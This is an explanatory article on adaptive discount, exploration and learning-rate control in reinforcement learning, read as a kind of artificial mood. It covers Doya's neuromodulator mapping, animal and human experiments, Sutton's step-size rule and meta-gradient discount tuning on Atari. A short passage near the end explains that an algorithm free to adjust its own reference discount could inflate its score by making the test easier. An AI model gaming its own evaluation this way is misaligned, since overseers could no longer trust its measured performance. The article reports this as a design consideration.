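# Adaptive discount, exploration and learning-rate control in reinforcement learning as artificial mood

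## What do the discount, exploration and learning rate do, and why compare them with moods?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. The agent might play a video game with points as the reward, or steer a robot across a room. Most of what it learns applies to specific situations, such as which move tends to bring reward in a given position. But a few numbers affect how it learns and acts in every situation. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to sooner ones. The learning rate sets how far one outcome shifts an estimate, and several other numbers set how often the agent tries actions that do not look best. Machine-learning papers usually call these control settings meta-parameters or hyperparameters.

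Engineers usually pick the control settings before training starts, but some agents contain a controller, a process that changes them in response to what happens to the agent. The settings may then drift over thousands of steps while affecting everything the agent does. Psychologists describe moods similarly. Researchers have noticed the likeness, and some have deliberately built agents with a "mood".

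### States, rewards and estimates

An agent deals with its environment in steps. At each step it is in some state (the position on a board, the readings of a robot's sensors), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, often a set of probabilities rather than one fixed choice per state. The aim is a large return, meaning the sum of all the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counted for less:

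G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay.

The agent cannot know the return in advance, so it estimates it. Its value function, V, estimates the return from each state, and another function, Q, estimates the return from taking a particular action in a state. An action's advantage is Q minus V, which measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average action in that state. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes it as whether the action does better or worse than expected. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the agent takes each half the time, the state is worth 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

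Learning consists of correcting these estimates, and the basic correction fits on one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The agent has just left state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The bracket holds the prediction error (or temporal-difference error), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate, α (alpha), is the fraction of that error by which the agent corrects its estimate. For example, if the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the new state has an estimated value of 5, and γ is 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The prediction error is therefore 1.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4.15. Q-learning, a standard algorithm covered as background in the survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), uses the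 same update with Q in place of V and the value of the best available next action as the expectation.

Both α and γ appear in that line, so they affect the estimate for every state the agent visits. Exploration affects the estimates indirectly, by influencing which states and rewards enter the calculation.

### The discount factor

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent should take the 1. With γ = 0.99, the same reward is worth about 1.81, so the agent should wait. The preference switches at γ ≈ 0.933.

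γ can be read as a horizon, with the agent looking roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. That gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the formula by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so the agent plans as if it will last about 1/(1 − γ) steps. If each step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and a reward exactly at the horizon keeps a little over a third of its face value. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters.

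A γ close to 1 makes an agent patient, but the long horizon also makes learning harder. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), explains why. If rewards average 1 per step, the value of a state is around 10 when γ is 0.9 and around 1,000 when γ is 0.999. At 0.999, the prediction error is mostly the difference between two very large estimates, and the latest reward barely affects it. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) adds that a discount below 1 often gives better results even on problems that clearly require a long view, especially early in training.

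The discount factor, γ, is formally part of the goal because it defines the return that the agent maximises. In practice, engineers often choose a shorter horizon than the one they care about to make learning easier. A controller that changes γ therefore changes what the agent pursues as well as how easily it learns, whereas changing the learning rate leaves the goal the same.

### The learning rate

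Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 from some action and, for once, gets 0. If nothing follows, the prediction error is just the reward minus the estimate. The estimate then drops to 9 with a learning rate of α = 0.1, or to 5 with α = 0.5.

Which response is better depends on whether the surprise was a fluke. If the action now always gives a reward of 0, then after five such outcomes the fast learner's estimate is down to 0.3, while the slow learner's is still at 5.9. If the action has always given 0 or 20 with equal probability, the correct estimate is still 10. The fast learner's estimate will fluctuate around 10 with a typical error of 5.8, compared with 2.3 for the slow learner.

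A learning rate can also be read as a length of memory. OIST gives the rule of thumb that averaging over about N past outcomes needs a learning rate of about 1/N, so 0.1 covers roughly the last ten outcomes and 0.5 the last two. In a world that never changes, it is best to weigh all past outcomes equally by shrinking the learning rate α as 1/t, where t is the number of outcomes so far. If the world does change, an agent that does this will adapt more and more slowly.

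### Exploration

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, to learn about them. An agent that never explores can get stuck, because if the best action gives a poor result on the first try, the agent may never go back to it. Engineers can set the amount of exploration in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

The crudest way to control exploration is to set the probability ε (epsilon) that the agent picks an action at random. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action that looks best nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random among all actions, including terrible ones.

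A temperature, τ, makes the choice depend on the estimates. Under the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power Q/τ. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 99.3% of the time at a low temperature of 0.2, but only 55% of the time at a high temperature of 5. Softmax has an advantage over a flat random rate when one action is much worse than the others. If three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and −10, an agent with ε = 0.1 takes the worst about one time in thirty, whereas a softmax agent at a temperature of 1 divides its choices almost evenly between the two good actions and takes the bad one about once in 100,000. The effect of a given temperature depends on the size of the values. If the two actions in the first example were worth 10 and 0, the agent would pick the better one 88% of the time at a temperature of 5.

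An entropy bonus affects the policy during learning by favouring policies with higher entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the choice probabilities are. For two actions, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely, 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1, and zero when the choice is certain. Xu and colleagues use a common kind of agent whose training objective includes the policy's entropy multiplied by a coefficient, and a larger coefficient keeps the policy from settling too soon. The coefficient is closely related to temperature, since the softmax rule gives the policy that maximises expected value plus τ times entropy.

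Finally, designers can encourage exploration with an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent gives itself, for instance for reaching a state it has not seen before. Moerland and colleagues separate it from extrinsic reward because it depends on the agent's own history and not on any resource in the world, so novelty, unlike food, can occur anywhere. The setting to adjust is the weight on the bonus. If a familiar place gives an extrinsic reward of 0.5 and an unvisited one gives only a novelty bonus of 1, the agent prefers the familiar place at a weight of 0.3 and the new one at 0.8. Unlike a random-action rate, this weight affects the value function, so the agent can learn to make long, deliberate trips to places it knows little about.

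### How psychologists separate moods from emotions

People usually distinguish emotions from moods by duration, object and cause. An emotion is short, is about something, and follows an event that the person can name, while a mood lasts longer, is diffuse, and often has no obvious trigger. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who has been irritable for some time from accumulated fatigue (a mood) and then flares up at a referee's decision (an emotion). In *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, Beedie, Terry and Lane (2005) counted how often people draw each distinction. Of 65 contributions to the academic literature, 62% cited duration and 41% cited intentionality, meaning being directed at something. Among 106 non-academics, cause was the most common answer at 65%, followed by duration at 40%.

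Mood has no agreed definition. *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026) reports that researchers mostly accept that moods and emotions differ but have not settled how, and that the American Psychological Association gives two definitions of mood, one of which is a short-lived emotional state. Philosophers also disagree about whether moods have an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) presents both the view that they have none and Peter Goldie's view that their object is the whole world.

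*Mood effects on semantic processes* describes emotions as preparing immediate responses and moods as tuning thought more generally. A prediction error resembles an emotion because it is tied to one event, and it is out of date a step later. A slowly changing discount factor or temperature is more like a mood, since it is not tied to any one event and alters how the agent handles all of them. The effects also look superficially alike. Rust mentions motivation and risk-taking among the things that a low mood changes, and an agent with a short horizon and little exploration will pass up distant rewards and stick to what it knows. In a biological version of the comparison, brain chemicals regulate these same settings.

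### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive settings

Whether a global setting is a candidate for a mood also depends on what changes it. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* describes mood as a background state that good and bad events each shift a little, so that it reflects their cumulative effect after the events have passed.

A setting that an engineer fixes by hand has no such history. According to Xu and colleagues, the discount factor is typically set this way and held constant throughout training. If a fixed setting resembles anything in psychology, it is temperament, a lasting disposition that some researchers place on a longer timescale than mood.

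Other settings follow a schedule. Engineers commonly lower the temperature as training goes on, which they call annealing, and a learning rate of 1/t also falls on a schedule. These settings resemble moods in that they change slowly and affect everything, but they depend only on how long training has run. Two agents on the same annealing schedule have the same temperature at step 100,000, even if one has won every game so far and the other has lost every game.

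A controller changes the discount, exploration or learning rate in response to the agent's experience. This is the only arrangement in which how things have gone for the agent can alter how it learns and acts in general, so it is the only serious candidate for a mood. Speed also matters, because a controller that reset the exploration temperature from scratch at every step, based on the agent's immediate situation, would produce something closer to a string of reactions.

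The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Xu and colleagues mention an old recipe that starts with γ = 0 and repeatedly raises it, but only once learning has had some success. If an engineer watches the run and decides when to raise γ, the controller is a person. The agent has its own very simple controller if the program makes the check, though that controller can only raise γ.

A change in behaviour is also easy to mistake for a change in a setting. A softmax agent becomes more decisive as it learns that one action is much better than another, even if the temperature is constant. Novelty bonuses shrink as places become familiar, even if their weight stays the same. Either change could make the agent seem less adventurous to an observer.

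Someone might make two claims about agents whose settings do respond to experience. The weaker claim is that the same description fits a controller and a mood, since each is a slow variable, driven by past outcomes, that alters processing throughout the system. This could be true and mean very little, because a cooling cup of coffee and a draining battery can also follow the same curve without doing the same job. The stronger claim is that the controller's state has the functional role of a mood, meaning that it has the same sorts of causes and effects and interacts with the agent's other states in the same way. This could be true without settling whether the agent feels anything. But even the claim about function is difficult to defend, because Rust reports broad agreement that moods and emotions are united by valence, their being pleasant or unpleasant, and it is hard to see what would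 make a discount factor of 0.9 either one.

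## Where did the idea that emotions set learning parameters come from?

The neuroscientist Kenji Doya came to the idea through a practical problem with robots. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), he observed that learning robots needed a human expert to tune their control settings, usually by trial and error, and that this kept most of them in the laboratory. Even very simple animals adjust to surroundings they could not have predicted without such an expert, so Doya inferred that the brain has its own way of adjusting how it learns, which he called metalearning. He proposed that certain brain chemicals do the adjusting and suggested thinking of emotion as the system that does it.

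### Four chemicals and four quantities

The chemicals are neuromodulators, which the brain releases widely and which change how many circuits respond or learn. Doya matched four of them to terms in the equations of reinforcement learning:

- Dopamine carries the prediction error.
- Serotonin controls the discount factor, γ.
- Noradrenaline controls the inverse temperature, β, which is 1 divided by the exploration temperature. A high β makes choices decisive, and a β near zero makes them random.
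- Acetylcholine controls the learning rate, α.

Doya described the scheme at length in 2002. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) call it one of the earliest, and perhaps the most influential, of many such mappings.

Dopamine had by far the best evidence. Recordings in the 1990s had shown that dopamine cells fire more when a reward exceeds the prediction, hold steady when it matches, and fire less when it falls short. This prediction error is a learning signal rather than a control setting, and the evidence for the three chemicals that Doya matched to settings was more indirect.

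Part of that case was anatomical. OIST explains that the cells that make these chemicals sit in a few areas of the brain stem and send fibres across much of the brain. That would suit a number like the learning rate, which has to reach every connection that learns, because a diffuse chemical can reach them all at once without the separate lines that ordinary cell-to-cell signalling would need. The timing also fits. According to Janelia's *New research provides insights into the inner workings of neuromodulation* (2025), neuromodulators regulate groups of neurons over slower timescales than ordinary neurotransmitters, and they help shape mood. This evidence shows that a diffuse chemical would be a sensible way to carry a setting, but it doesn't establish that any particular chemical carries any particular setting.

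In brief remarks on emotion, Doya complained that neurobiologists had studied it mainly as a set of emergency programs, such as escaping and freezing, and had neglected its influence on learning. He thought that many affective disorders arise when learning systems go out of control, and he recommended treating emotion as "the metalearning system", which identifies it with the controller rather than the settings it controls. He wrote of "emotion" where a psychologist might have written of "mood", since a slow, diffuse chemical influence is more like a mood. He proposed these ideas as a research programme and had no experiments on emotion to support them. Later designers assigned specific emotions to individual parameters.

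### Tuning the settings by comparing recent and long-run reward

A controller needs a signal that indicates whether its current settings are working. Nicolas Schweighofer and Doya proposed one in 2003. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (Cook, Swart and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a comparison between a medium-term and a long-term running average of reward. Schweighofer and Doya suggested that dopamine cells carry both averages, the medium-term one in brief bursts and the long-term one in steady background firing.

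In the original algorithm, random noise keeps nudging the settings, and the algorithm retains the nudges that coincide with better-than-usual reward. Khamassi and Tzafestas (2016), in *Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning*, print a version without the noise, in which the comparison sets exploration directly:

Δr̄(t) = (r(t) − r̄(t)) / τ₁

Δr̿(t) = (r̄(t) − r̿(t)) / τ₂

β(t) = F( μ (r̄(t) − r̿(t)) )

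Here r is the latest reward, r̄ is the short-term average, and r̿ is the long-term average, which lags behind the short-term one. The time constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how slowly each average moves. F is a linear function that keeps β positive, and μ sets how strongly β reacts.

Suppose that τ₁ is 10, τ₂ is 100, and β is 5 plus the short-term average minus the long-term average. The agent has earned a reward of 6 per step for a long time, so both averages are 6 and β is 5. Then the reward drops to 1. On the first step with the lower reward, the short-term average changes by (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5, to 5.5. The long-term average does not change yet, because the two averages were equal when the step began. The difference is now −0.5, so β falls to 4.5.

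After 25 steps at the lower reward, the short-term average is 1.36, the long-term average is still 5.28, and β is down to 1.08. The agent now explores more. Given a choice between actions worth 1 and 0, it picks the better one 75% of the time, down from 99% before the change. But if the reward stays at 1, the long-term average eventually falls to match the short-term one. By step 300, β is back to 4.7 and the agent is as decisive as before, although it receives only a sixth of its earlier reward. The algorithm therefore responds to falling reward rather than low reward, as do models of mood as momentum.

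Khamassi and Tzafestas tested their version on a simulated robot that had to hold a person's attention, scored from 0 to 10. The robot had six actions, each with an adjustable parameter such as speed or angle, and the best combination switched every 1,000 steps. A second formula widened the range of parameter values it tried whenever recent reward fell behind. In earlier runs with fixed settings, a wide range had kept the robot from ever performing precisely, while a narrow one had let it reach 10 but not find the new best value after a switch. Over ten simulations of the harder task, the best fixed setting plateaued at about 6. A rival method that explored according to its uncertainty adapted faster at first but then got steadily worse because it averaged the two situations together. The reward-comparison controller started slowly, then learned to need only short bursts of exploration and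 reached 10.

This is a good result, but only for exploration on one simple task. It doesn't show whether the same signal could find a good discount factor. An engineer still has to choose τ₁ and τ₂, and the right values depend on how quickly the world changes, which is part of what the agent needs to find out.

### Serotonin and waiting

If serotonin sets the discount factor, raising serotonin should make an animal more patient. Early recordings were consistent with this. OIST describes a 2011 experiment in which serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe, a cluster in the brain stem, fired more while rats waited for food or water.

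Experimenters have since used light to switch these cells on and off, and Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki review the results in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (2021). Mice that had to hold their nose in a port to get a reward waited longer when their serotonin cells were activated. The same stimulation did not prolong spontaneous pokes, so the mice probably weren't waiting longer just because it was pleasant. A separate study confirmed the effect on waiting. In another, silencing the cells at the moment of decision made animals choose more impulsively, and activating them made their choices less impulsive.

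These results match Doya's prediction. But when his own group varied the probability and timing of the reward, stimulation prolonged waiting most when the reward was very likely but its timing was uncertain. A higher γ should raise the value of delayed rewards in general, and the group concluded that a simple model based on discounted reward could hardly account for the pattern. They proposed that stimulation makes the mouse overestimate the chance that a reward is coming. If a mouse knows that food always arrives after three seconds, it can give up at four. If it doesn't know the timing, it has to judge whether the food is late or not coming at all, so its confidence strongly affects how long it waits. On this account, serotonin prolongs waiting by changing the mouse's belief about whether a reward is coming, without changing its discount factor.

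The effect also depended on where the serotonin went. Stimulating the fibres that reach the orbitofrontal cortex worked nearly as well as stimulating the source, while stimulating those in the medial prefrontal cortex worked only when the timing was uncertain. Stimulation in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on waiting. Doya and colleagues accept that the serotonin system sends different signals to different targets. This weakens the anatomical argument, which relied on one chemical carrying the same value everywhere.

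### One chemical, several jobs

As early as 2002, *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan) offered an alternative to Doya's reading of serotonin. It treated serotonin as dopamine's opponent, an idea that ties serotonin to punishment more than to patience. The one-to-one scheme already looked strained by the time of Doya's next major review, *Modulators of decision making* (2008). That review tabulated experiments in which serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline and glutamate each affected choices about delayed rewards. The same table also listed serotonin under switching and exploration.

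Later experiments also linked serotonin to the learning rate. Doya and colleagues describe one in which mice chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. Stimulating their serotonin cells raised the learning rate, but only after long pauses between trials. Other studies tied serotonin to anxiety, movement and social contact.

Doya and colleagues responded by replacing the original hypothesis with a broader one, that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with plenty of time can learn gradually, explore widely and wait for distant rewards, so one signal would shift α, β and γ together. This is arguably closer to a mood than the 1999 version, because it ties one general condition to a style of behaviour. It is also harder to refute, since almost any effect of serotonin could count as a sensible response to having more time. Doya and colleagues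 call it a conjecture and acknowledge that many observations do not fit it.

Noradrenaline's effect depends on how the cells that release it fire. Lee and colleagues explain that brief bursts over a low background accompany focused exploitation of a known option, whereas a high background level accompanies distractibility and exploration. Doya had the bursts in mind when he linked noradrenaline to decisive choice. Starting from the background level instead gives the opposite relationship, in which more noradrenaline means a lower β.

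### Dopamine, noradrenaline and the learning rate

Cook and colleagues tested learning-rate control in people. In a double-blind experiment, 102 participants did the same task on two days, once after 20 mg of methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin) and once after a placebo. Methylphenidate raises levels of the catecholamines dopamine and noradrenaline by blocking the transporters that clear them away.

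On each trial, participants chose between a blue and a green box, one of which was more likely to win points. In stable phases the odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials, and in volatile phases they reversed every 10 to 30 trials. A good learner should therefore use a higher learning rate in the volatile phases.

The gap between participants' learning rates in volatile and stable phases was larger on methylphenidate than on the placebo. This effect was limited to what they learned from their own wins and losses. Participants also received advice on which box to pick, shown as a coloured frame, and the drug did not significantly change how they learned to trust it. They chose the better box on 69% of trials on both the drug and the placebo.

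In Doya's mapping, the learning rate is set by acetylcholine, which is not a catecholamine. The result fits the 2003 algorithm better, because there dopamine supplies the averages that the controller compares, whichever chemical then sets the rate. But the drug raises both dopamine and noradrenaline, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It is good evidence that neuromodulators influence how people adjust a learning parameter, but weak evidence that a particular chemical controls a particular parameter.

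Work on rats suggests another role for dopamine, controlling exploration, which Doya had assigned to noradrenaline. Cinotti, Coutureau and colleagues had found that a dopamine-blocking drug made rats explore more without affecting how they learned. They built on this in *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long-term changes in rat behaviour* (2024), which followed 24 rats over 24 sessions with three levers, one of which was the most likely to give a reward. The best lever changed every 24 trials. By the end of the easier blocks, the rats were choosing it 45% of the time in the first six sessions and 63% in the last six.

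A model with fixed settings could not reproduce this improvement, even when it carried its estimates over between sessions. A model could reproduce it if the average reward rate controlled either the learning rate or the inverse temperature. The rats' behaviour therefore supports the idea of a controller but does not identify which setting it controls. Cinotti and colleagues had reasoned that an animal doing well should lower its learning rate to avoid overreacting to noise, but when they fitted a separate learning rate to each stage of training, the rates rose as the rats improved.

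### Agents built on the mapping

Lee and colleagues turned the biology back into engineering, for agents that must go on learning as their tasks change. Their agent, called Doya-DaYu, combines Doya's mapping with a theory by the neuroscientists Peter Dayan and Angela Yu, who linked acetylcholine and noradrenaline to different kinds of uncertainty. The formulas are short:

α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average of E over the available actions)

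E is the uncertainty that more experience would remove, and A is the randomness of the outcomes themselves. To estimate E, the agent trains several copies of its learner and measures how much their estimates differ. If E is 1 for every action and A is 3, then α is 0.25 and β is 1. If something changes and E rises to 9, α rises to 0.75 and β falls to 0.11. The agent then learns three times as fast, and when choosing between two actions worth 1 and 0, it picks the better one only 53% of the time, down from 73%.

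Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a bandit problem, where it had to choose among options with random payoffs that changed without warning. They report that adapting the settings worked better than two standard methods, although results varied a lot.

The design departs from Doya in ways that matter for the comparison with mood. It leaves out serotonin, because Lee and colleagues found no convincing account of what makes serotonin levels rise and fall, so nothing adjusts the discount factor. It also replaces the global learning rate with a separate one for each action in each state, high where the agent is ignorant and low where outcomes are merely noisy. This is sensible engineering, but it removes the diffuseness that made the learning rate resemble a mood.

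In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, a July 2026 overview of what robotics might learn from brains, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues describe diffuse modes that they call "moods", in quotation marks. They regard these modes as basic regulators of cognition and learning that respond to how informative, safe or risky the environment seems. One is an exploratory mode, shaped largely by noradrenaline, in which arousal, sensitivity to sensory input and learning rates all increase. At the other extreme are modes such as learned helplessness, in which an animal stops exploring and disengages.

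Pezzulo and colleagues offer no experiment to support the label. They also discuss feelings in a different part of the paper, under the system that monitors the body and manages its energy. There they place joy and sadness, the sense of things as good or bad, and the breakdown of regulation in depression. Even if both accounts are right, a low mood could be a mode of exploration, a state of the body's energy budget, or some combination.

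### From setting a parameter to being a mood

Neuromodulators could set learning parameters without moods being those settings. Serotonin makes the two ideas easy to confuse, because many antidepressants raise it and it also affects how long animals wait. These effects don't show that a low mood is a short horizon, since a chemical can influence two things without making them the same. The body uses most of its serotonin outside the brain, to regulate blood pressure and the movement of the gut, and neither of these is a mood.

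Neuromodulators could therefore set every parameter on Doya's list even if moods were something else. The methylphenidate result, for instance, would hold whether or not the drug changed how anyone felt. And if Doya matched neuromodulators to the wrong parameters, as much of the later evidence suggests, moods might still be parameter settings that the brain controls by some other means.

Mood could also correspond to more than one part of the algorithm. In Khamassi and Tzafestas's version, β is a setting, but the difference between the two reward averages is a better candidate in one respect. It is positive when rewards are better than usual and negative when they are worse, so it at least has something like the good and bad directions that a setting lacks.

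## How can an agent tune its own discount and learning rate by gradient?

Comparing recent with long-run reward can show an agent that things have got worse, but not which way to move a setting. The agent has to find the direction by trying random changes, or a designer has to build it in, as Khamassi and Tzafestas did when they made β fall when reward falls. Gradient methods calculate the direction. The learning update is a formula that includes the setting, so calculus can show how a slightly different setting would have changed the outcome. The agent then moves the setting in the direction that would have helped. It follows what researchers call a meta-gradient, the derivative of later performance with respect to a control setting, taken through the learning update.

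### Sutton's rule for learning rates

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, did this for the learning rate of a very simple learner, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight has its own learning rate. With a single input x, one step of the rule looks like this:

δ = y − w x

b ← b + θ δ x h

α = eᵇ

w ← w + α δ x

h ← (1 − α x²) h + α δ x

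Here y is the correct answer, w is the weight, and δ is the error. The learning rate α is stored as its logarithm, b, which keeps it positive. The meta step size, θ, sets how fast b moves. The last quantity, h, is a fading record of recent corrections to the weight. (If the bracket in the last line would be negative, the rule uses zero.)

Suppose x is always 1, the weight starts at 0, α is 0.1, θ is 0.01 and h is 0. The correct answer is 10, so the error is 10. The learning rate doesn't change yet, because h is still 0. The weight rises to 1, and h becomes 1.

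If the correct answer is 10 again, the next error is 9, which has the same sign as h. So b increases by 0.01 × 9 × 1 = 0.09, and the learning rate rises to 0.109. But if the correct answer has jumped to −8, the error is −9, b falls by 0.09, and the learning rate drops to 0.091.

Two errors in a row with the same sign mean that the first correction was too small, and a higher learning rate would have brought the weight closer to the right value. Errors that alternate in sign mean that the learner is overshooting or reacting to noise, so it should correct less. Sutton's rule thus uses the signs of later errors to distinguish a real change from noise.

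The rule follows from calculus, because the squared error depends on the weight, and the weight depends on the learning rate that produced it. For one input, h is an estimate of how much the current weight would change if b had been slightly higher. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to b is −δ x h, so the step that reduces the error is +θ δ x h, as in the second line. Differentiating the weight update gives the line for h. With many inputs, the rule takes some shortcuts to reduce computation.

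In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024), Degris, Javed, Sutton and colleagues compared Sutton's rule with RMSProp and Adam, which most deep-learning systems use to scale their updates. Both methods divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients, regardless of whether this reduces the error. In one test, the learner tracked a single drifting number through noise, and the speed of the drift changed every 50,000 steps. The best learning rate is 0.62 when the drift and the noise are equally large, and about 0.1 when the drift is a tenth as large. Faster drift produces bigger errors and therefore bigger gradients, so RMSProp lowered the rate when it should have raised it. Sutton's rule followed the best rate closely.

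In a second test, the correct weights for 15 of 20 inputs were always zero, while the other five were +1 or −1, and one of those five changed sign every 20 samples. Sutton's rule learned low rates for the constant weights and high rates for the changing ones. It did as well as a learner whose rates Degris and colleagues had set knowing which weights would change. Adam did slightly worse than a plain learner with one fixed rate.

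The rule's weakness is its own step size, θ, which can be harder to tune by hand than a fixed learning rate. When Degris and colleagues made the flipping weights ten times smaller or larger, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best fixed learning rate for the plain learner did not change.

The separate learning rates are also a problem for the comparison with mood, as they were in Lee and colleagues' Doya-DaYu agent. A learner with 20 inputs has 20 learning rates, and none of them affects everything it does.

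### Extending the method to the discount factor

In 2018, Xu and colleagues applied the same principle to the return. This was the method that brought meta-gradients into large-scale reinforcement learning, and a later project built an explicit artificial mood on it. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent learns from one stretch of experience, using its current discount factor γ.
2. The algorithm scores the updated agent on the next stretch of experience, using a fixed reference discount, γ′.
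3. It differentiates the score back through the update, to find how γ affected it.
4. It moves γ a little in the direction that would have improved the score.

The second step resembles testing a statistical model on data not used to fit it. Xu and colleagues credit Sutton's 1992 paper with doing this continuously during learning. The third step uses the chain rule to find γ's effect on the score. It multiplies γ's effect on the agent's new parameters by those parameters' effect on the score.

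The simplest case is an agent that only predicts. Suppose that it estimates state S at 0 and the next state, S′, at 1. It moves from S to S′ and gets no reward. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the usual update gives

V(S) ← 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0] = 0.25

Further experience then shows that the correct value, using the reference discount, was 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625. Two derivatives are needed:

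- Raising V(S) changes the squared error at a rate of −2 × (1 − 0.25) = −1.5.
- Raising γ changes V(S) at a rate of α × V(S′) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Their product, −0.75, is the meta-gradient. It is negative, so a higher γ would have reduced the error. With a meta step size of 0.1, γ rises by 0.075 to 0.575. If the agent repeated the update from the same starting point, it would estimate S at 0.2875, which is closer to 1.

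If the correct value had been 0, the meta-gradient would have been +0.25 and γ would have fallen to 0.475. Whether γ rises or falls depends on whether giving the future more weight would have made the prediction more accurate, not on whether that future is good or bad. Suppose that S′ is worth −1 and the correct value of S is −1. The update gives −0.25, both derivatives change sign, and their product is again −0.75. So γ rises to 0.575, as before, although the agent has discovered that its situation is worse than it estimated.

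An agent that also chooses actions needs a different score, so Xu and colleagues used a standard measure of whether an update improves a policy. An update scores well if it made actions in the second stretch more likely when they turned out better than the value function predicted, and less likely when they turned out worse. The algorithm moves γ towards values that would have produced higher-scoring updates. The score depends on whether outcomes beat expectations, but a good outcome can push γ up or down, depending on how γ affected the probability of the action.

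A low discount factor, γ, can improve predictions even when later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Xu and colleagues showed this with a ten-step chain in which half the steps gave a reliable reward of 0.1 and the other half gave random rewards that averaged zero. They let each state have its own γ and scored predictions with a reference discount of 1, so every reward counted fully. The method learned a high γ at the reliable steps and a low one at the noisy steps. A low γ cuts off everything that follows, which stopped the noise from swamping the small, reliable rewards.

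### Results on 57 Atari games

Xu and colleagues then tested the method on 57 Atari games, a standard benchmark. They started from IMPALA, an agent that learns a policy and a value function together, and trained a separate copy on each game for 200 million frames. Each agent now used a single adapted γ for all states, because letting γ vary between states had brought no significant benefit in early trials. Some versions also adapted λ (lambda), which controls how much the agent relies on rewards it has received rather than on its existing estimates of future rewards.

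The scores below are medians across the games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%. Tests with "human starts" begin from a position that a human player had reached. Tests with "no-op starts" begin with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, as in training. The columns give the agent's fixed discount or, if it adapted γ, the reference discount.

| Settings adapted | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
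|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ only | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ only | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Adapting γ helped in every column, but by very different amounts. On human starts with a discount of 0.99, it raised the median from 144.4% to 233.2%. But 0.99 was a poor choice, since just fixing γ at 0.995 raised the median to 211.9%. Adapting γ improved on that stronger baseline too, reaching 267.9%. On no-op starts at 0.995, the gain was smaller, from 257.1% to 275.5%.

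The method also worked fairly well with a poor reference. With the reference at 0.99, the adaptive agent's median score on human starts was 233.2%, compared with 211.9% for the best fixed discount that Xu and colleagues tried. A bad fixed discount can lower the score considerably. With the discount fixed at 0.999, the median was just 114.9%.

These results don't show that changing γ during training helped. The fixed agent used the same γ in all 57 games, whereas the adaptive agent could find a different one for each. Some of the gain may therefore have come from matching the discount to the game, which an engineer could do in advance with enough effort. Separating the two effects would require comparing the adaptive agent with the best constant γ for each game. A mood is supposed to respond to how things are going, so good per-game tuning would be only weak evidence that the adaptive discount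 acts like one.

A value function that has learned short-sighted returns becomes inaccurate if γ rises, and the policy may be out of date too. Xu and colleagues therefore gave both networks the current γ as an additional input, so that they could learn what to predict and do at different discounts. Without this input, the median on human starts was only 183%, which is worse than leaving γ fixed at 0.995. With the input, a change in γ can immediately alter which actions the agent picks, as well as what it learns from each reward.

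The system did not adapt its learning rate, which fell linearly from 0.0006 to zero during training, regardless of what happened in the game. The weight on the entropy bonus, which encourages exploration, stayed at 0.01. The system adapted only one or two settings, although people sometimes describe it as tuning its own learning.

### A fixed standard and a constantly moving setting

The reference discount, γ′, stays constant while the agent learns. If the algorithm could adjust γ′ as well, it could improve its score by making the test easier. In the prediction task, for example, a reference discount of 0 would leave only the next reward to predict. Xu and colleagues therefore fixed γ′ at a value they considered a good stand-in for the agent's real aim.

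This qualifies the earlier point that changing γ changes what an agent pursues. The return that the agent learns to maximise does change, but the algorithm keeps a new γ only insofar as it helps the agent do well under a fixed reference discount. A long losing streak might push γ down to 0.95, but the algorithm would still evaluate the agent's play at 0.995.

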